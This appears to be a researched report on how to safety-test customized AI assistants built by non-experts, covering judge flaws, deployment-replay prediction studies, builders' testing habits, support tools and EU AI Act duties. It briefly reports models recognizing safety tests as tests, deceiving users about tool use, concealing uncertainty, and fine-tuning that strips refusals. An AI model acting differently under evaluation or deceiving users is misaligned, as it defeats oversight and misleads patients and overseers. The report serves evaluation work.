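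Before-and-after testing works less well when customization changes the style of the answers, because judges also react to style. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice science questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, the judge, marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. One small Qwen model's harmfulness score rose from 27% to 49%, though the model had mostly lost the ability to answer in sentences.

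The same study shows that whether a model appears more or less safe after training can depend on the test. Llama-3.1-8B trained on arithmetic problems was safer than the original on one list of harmful requests and less safe on another. Reading a sample of answers would catch the single-letter answers, but disagreements between lists are harder to settle because each result may be accurate for the kinds of request on its list.

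Testing 300 requests on two versions, with three tries each, would give the judge 1,800 answers to label. Writing the requests and labeling the answers would cost about $5 at the rate researchers paid to test the 782 custom GPTs. A vendor could run this test for every customized assistant, and an IT firm could too if the tool has a programming interface. The receptionist, who can read about 120 answers in an afternoon, would need 15 afternoons to read them all.

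To check one model, a builder needs to test the version that patients will use, and test again if she retrains it. She doesn't need to repeat the training, which costs more. Researchers who want to know whether a kind of data is dangerous do need to repeat it with several random seeds. The Canadian team paid OpenAI $17.42 for each training run on Alpaca and $37.95 for each on Dolly, so five runs cost about $87 or $190.

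Getting permission to run safety tests may be harder than paying for them. While the team was testing GPT-4o mini, OpenAI flagged the team's account for generating political campaign material. One section of SORRY-Bench contains ten requests for such material, and the researchers had to drop them to continue. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their retrieval test to avoid a ban. If Canadian government researchers can trigger a warning, a clinic's IT firm can too, unless the vendor provides an approved way to run safety tests.

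### Whether scores predict what happens in use

A perfectly repeatable test could still measure something that makes no difference to patients. The best evidence that a test matters would be a study showing that customized assistants with worse scores later cause more harm or draw more complaints, but no such study appears to have been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict real-world behavior. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

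OpenAI has come closest to testing whether a model's behavior in safety tests predicts its behavior after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. A judge counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new answers, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use, then did the same for real conversations after the model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series.

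The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's conventional test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the conventional test, which is close to chance. Models also recognized conventional tests as tests much more often than they did the replayed conversations.

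That counts against short lists of difficult requests, but the replay method has weaknesses too. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also underestimated one misbehavior 21-fold, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual rate was 35.2.

The study can't show whether a clinic's test predicts harm. OpenAI left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, and it compared successive general models rather than customized assistants. An LLM judge also supplied both the forecast and the outcome, so if it missed a kind of bad medical advice before release, it would also miss that advice afterward.

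Outsiders can use a rougher version of the method. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and predicted real misalignment rates to within a factor of about three on average. Predictions were much worse for tasks involving tools. Predictions of concealed uncertainty also got about three times worse when the judge couldn't see the model's private reasoning. Outsiders usually can't see that reasoning, so concealed uncertainty may be especially hard for them to measure.

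A clinic could use the idea on a small scale by testing its new assistant on old patient letters that were not used to train it. A nurse could then compare the assistant's answers with the clinic's real replies. The letters would contain few harmful requests, but they would include the questions that matter most, about feverish babies and missed tablets.

One clinic could never collect enough cases to show that test scores predict harm. With 1,000 conversations a month, a fault that occurs 35 times in 100,000 would appear about once every three months. A vendor could pool data from several hundred assistants, scoring each before launch and having specialists review a random sample of real conversations without seeing the scores. Complaints alone wouldn't be enough, because a patient who gets a confident wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. The worst assistants would never launch,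 so the vendor would have to allow for a narrow range of scores among the rest.

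## How much can be left to non-experts

How much safety work falls to a non-expert builder depends on the safeguard. Suppose a receptionist is building an assistant for her clinic. If the vendor limits what the tool can change, she has almost nothing to do. If the vendor checks her training file and the trained model, she has to respond sensibly when it rejects either one. If she has to test the finished assistant herself on old letters, she must choose the letters, read the answers and recognize the bad ones. She also needs a test plan and the time to repeat it after every edit.

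Even OpenAI's technical customers often couldn't tell why the company had rejected their files, and nobody appears to have studied how non-experts handle such a rejection. Researchers know more about how non-experts write instructions and test the results.

### What builders write and how they test it

An early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), followed ten people trying to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3 using only written instructions. Only three of them had little or no programming experience, according to *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang by AI2050, a program that helped fund her. Participants tried ideas as they thought of them and struggled to make systematic progress. They also wrote to the model as they would to a person. They were polite, and they avoided repeating an instruction even after the researchers told them repetition helped.

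Models have improved so much since GPT-3 that the tip about repetition may be out of date. But Yang's warning about testing still applies. She called it "very dangerous" to conclude from three correct-sounding answers that ChatGPT can give medical advice.

In a much larger study, builders also held a median of three test conversations. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 87 college educators who built 214 chatbots with Playlab, a no-code tool. These builders were better prepared than the receptionist because they were taking an online course that covered AI's limitations, how to write instructions and how to judge answers.

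Playlab gave the chatbots' creators a template for writing instructions, and 27 of the chatbots still had the unedited template. The instructions for the other 187 all described something the chatbot should do. About 71% also set some limit, usually on accuracy or subject matter, but fewer than 10% dealt with the risk that the model would make things up, and 1.6% mentioned confidentiality.

The researchers sorted the chatbots by how thoroughly their builders had tested them:

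| Builder's testing | Share of chatbots |
|---|---|
| Tested, revised and tested again | 14% |
| Ran a few tests without much revision | 29% |
| Explored casually | 39% |
| Little or none | 19% |

For 61% of the chatbots with any test conversations, the builder held all of them within one day, before anyone else used the chatbot.

### What their tests missed

Thirty-six of the chatbots reached students or other intended users, who held 902 conversations with them. The builders had already tried 91% of the kinds of routine request that these users made. But users also misused 14 of the chatbots in a total of 23 ways, such as asking for finished answers or ghostwritten work, and the builders had tested only six of the 23.

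Giving away answers made up 38% of the failures with real users but only 4% of those in the builders' own tests. In 92% of these cases with real users, the instructions already told the chatbot not to give direct answers. The builders had written the right rule but seldom tried to get the chatbot to break it. At the clinic, a similar failure might happen when a worried parent keeps asking for a dose after the assistant has told her to phone. When testing the assistant, the receptionist would probably ask once, see the right reply and move on.

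Chatbots whose builders had tested more did not fail less often with real users (a rank correlation of 0.05). Testing may still help somewhat, because with only 36 chatbots the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.37, and because builders of more difficult chatbots may have tested more. Xiao and colleagues plausibly suggest that the builders tested the wrong things. They recommend running one test conversation for each kind of misuse that earlier users attempted, which even a busy teacher could manage.

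A more structured form doesn't remove the problem. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 middle school teachers about an hour to build and test chatbots. Their tool had separate boxes for a chatbot's purpose and its rules, a test chat, and a button to have a second model check an answer. The chatbots' behavior matched the teachers' rules in 70.4% of cases and the purpose the teachers had stated in 59.3%. More time might have improved both figures, but many builders won't spend longer than an hour.

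### Librarians build assistants for law professors

In fall 2024, Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab built custom GPTs for half a dozen professors, using a process it thought professors could later manage alone. The lab's *Building chatbots for Harvard Law School professors* describes the work as a pilot rather than a rigorous study.

The librarians asked each professor for documents, sample questions and satisfactory answers. They then tested each assistant with easy factual questions, harder analytical ones and questions its documents didn't cover. They repeated some questions after every change and compared the answers with those of ordinary ChatGPT. They recorded each answer's correctness, consistency, coverage and coherence in a spreadsheet.

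This is far more testing than most of the Playlab builders did, and it uncovered serious faults. The assistants cited cases that didn't exist and invented quotations. They sometimes failed to find a passage even when the question used its exact words. An assistant took minutes to set up but hours to improve, and eventually further changes helped little or made it worse. The professors graded their assistants between D and B+, though most of the students who gave early feedback found them helpful.

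Newer models would probably do better, but the case also shows that some errors take expertise to spot. According to the Library Innovation Lab, some mistakes were obvious to anyone, while others would seem plausible to a student. The clinic's receptionist could likewise find a wrong answer about insulin and fasting plausible. The librarians also tested carefully for accuracy but had no step for harmful requests, so they might not have noticed if the model had become less likely to refuse them.

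### Trials of warnings, templates and generated tests

Since most builders won't have a team of librarians, a tool could guide them with advice, warnings or ready-made tests. None of the published trials seems to have measured whether any of these makes a non-expert's finished assistant refuse more harmful requests or express its confidence more accurately.

Written advice is easy to ignore. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people used an AI assistant to get help with software. Participants called the guidelines for writing requests "not necessary" because trying again was faster. Templates are easy to ignore too. Half of the Playlab chatbots had no restrictions written by the educator, and 13% of the instructions still contained unfilled blanks.

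Warnings can make people think of more risks. *Farsight* (2024) tested a tool that shows builders news reports of AI failures related to their instructions and suggests who might be harmed. Forty-two Google employees first listed possible harms of one AI feature. Each then used the full tool, a simpler version of it, or an ordinary written guide on a second feature, and listed harms of a third without help. Those who had used the full tool named 2.4 more harms for the third feature than for the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The written guide made almost no difference.

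On average, the additional harms were rated no more likely or severe, but the raters barely agreed with one another. Half of the participants were software engineers, so a receptionist might respond differently. The trial also ended with the list of harms, and a builder who foresees a problem may not know how to fix it. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings during real conversations, but with 45 chatbot users rather than builders.

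Generated tests can help people who would otherwise test a chatbot only in the ways they expect it to be used. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for situations in which a chatbot's instructions might produce behavior its builders don't want, shows them the chatbot's reply, and lets them revise the instructions. Participants found these cases more useful for finding improvements than standard generated ones. Six online communities used the tool for five days. TeachTune, described in *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026), has simulated students with different abilities and traits talk to a teacher's chatbot.

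The closest thing to a trial of safety asked nothing of the builder. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, took the ten most-used chatbots from the same course for educators and left the teachers' instructions unchanged. They added software that extracts the teacher's requirements from those instructions, introduces the chatbot to the student, and reminds the model at every turn to avoid six common failures. They randomly assigned 200 college students to the original chatbots or the modified ones, and an LLM judge labeled the conversations:

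| Failure | Original chatbots | With the added software |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Gave too much information at once | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Asked too many questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Broke a restriction set by the teacher | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Gave incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Gave the answer away too early | 6.0% | 9.8% |

The added software did not target the last failure, and with 100 students in each group, a rise that small could easily be chance. The drops in broken restrictions and incorrect content matter more for a clinic. However, the students were paid to play a role, and the judge counted the same failures that Liu and colleagues had designed the software to prevent. A restriction in this study might be an instruction not to write a student's essay, so the trial doesn't measure how often assistants comply with harmful requests. It does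 show that a vendor can make an assistant follow its builder's rules more closely without any work by the builder.

### Who is legally responsible

A builder who can't test an assistant properly may still be responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a model or system and supplies it, or puts a system into service under their own name. Customizing a model can make a builder its provider, but the threshold is high.

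Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's highest risk class. The new provider's duties, such as documenting training data, apply only to the modification.

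The clinic would be nowhere near this. A standard estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of text fragments the model processes in training. Suppose the receptionist trains a model with 8 billion weights on her 400 letters, each 500 fragments long, in three passes. D is then 600,000 and C is about 2.9 × 10¹⁶. The lowest threshold, 3.3 × 10²², is more than a million times higher. Writing instructions and uploading documents involve no training, so they don't count toward the threshold at all.

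The amount of computing used to customize a model is a poor guide to how much safety it loses, since Guo and colleagues undid most of a Llama model's refusals by training it on only 100 harmless examples. A clinic could do similar damage without taking on any duties as the model's provider.

Changing an assistant's purpose can bring much heavier duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, a person who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. That person must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, test its accuracy and arrange for human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, and some AI that counts as a medical device is also high-risk.

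| What the clinic does | Its likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Writes instructions and uploads leaflets about opening hours and blood tests | Not a model provider, and the use is not high-risk |
| Fine-tunes a model on 400 letters for the same purpose | The same |
| Has the assistant decide which patients need urgent care | Possibly the provider of a high-risk system |

The receptionist's instruction, "Always answer, never send people elsewhere", could unintentionally move the clinic toward the last row. Lawyers could argue about whether a family practice's assistant performs emergency triage, but the receptionist is unlikely to realize that her instruction raises a legal question.

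The original provider normally has to give a new high-risk provider the information and technical access it needs, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore rule out triage in its terms and leave the clinic with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to meet them. Stanford HAI reports in a brief that OpenAI has argued that its models aren't high-risk if, among other precautions, its guidelines exclude high-risk uses. In the same brief, Stanford HAI urges policymakers to focus on overseeing how people use models after release.

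The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them, and chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. The original Act also set 2 August 2026 as the start date for duties on listed high-risk uses such as triage, and 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a clinic should check the current text of the Act before relying on the original or proposed dates.

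Outside the EU, organizations can be liable under ordinary law for what their chatbots tell people. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### Dividing the work

People who would leave more to builders point out that only builders know the setting. In *Empowering Educators in the Age of AI* (2025), two instructors built four custom GPTs for their course on research methods, and their knowledge of the subject shaped each one. A vendor would not know that a particular clinic closes early on Fridays, or that its older leaflet on blood tests is wrong about insulin, so the vendor's general test would miss errors on either point.

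People who would leave more to vendors cite the time testing takes as well as the skill. If writing a good test request takes five minutes, the receptionist would need 25 hours to write the 300 required for a reasonably precise result. A vendor could write them once and use them for every customer. Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic requests for their two government chatbots and used templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. They then started building a testing platform for their whole organization. A hospital group could do the same for its clinics, and it would know more about medicine than a software vendor.

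These arguments concern different parts of the job, so a tool could divide the work between staff and software. The form could ask, "Which questions must always go to a person?" In a few minutes, a nurse could list feverish babies, breathing trouble and missed insulin, and give the right response to each. The vendor's software would write varied and insistent versions of those questions, add its own harmful requests, and test the customized model on all of them after every edit. It would then show the nurse the answers that seemed wrong, next to the aligned model's answers. Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, but the receptionist wouldn't have to invent misuse she has never seen or judge medical advice she isn't qualified to give.
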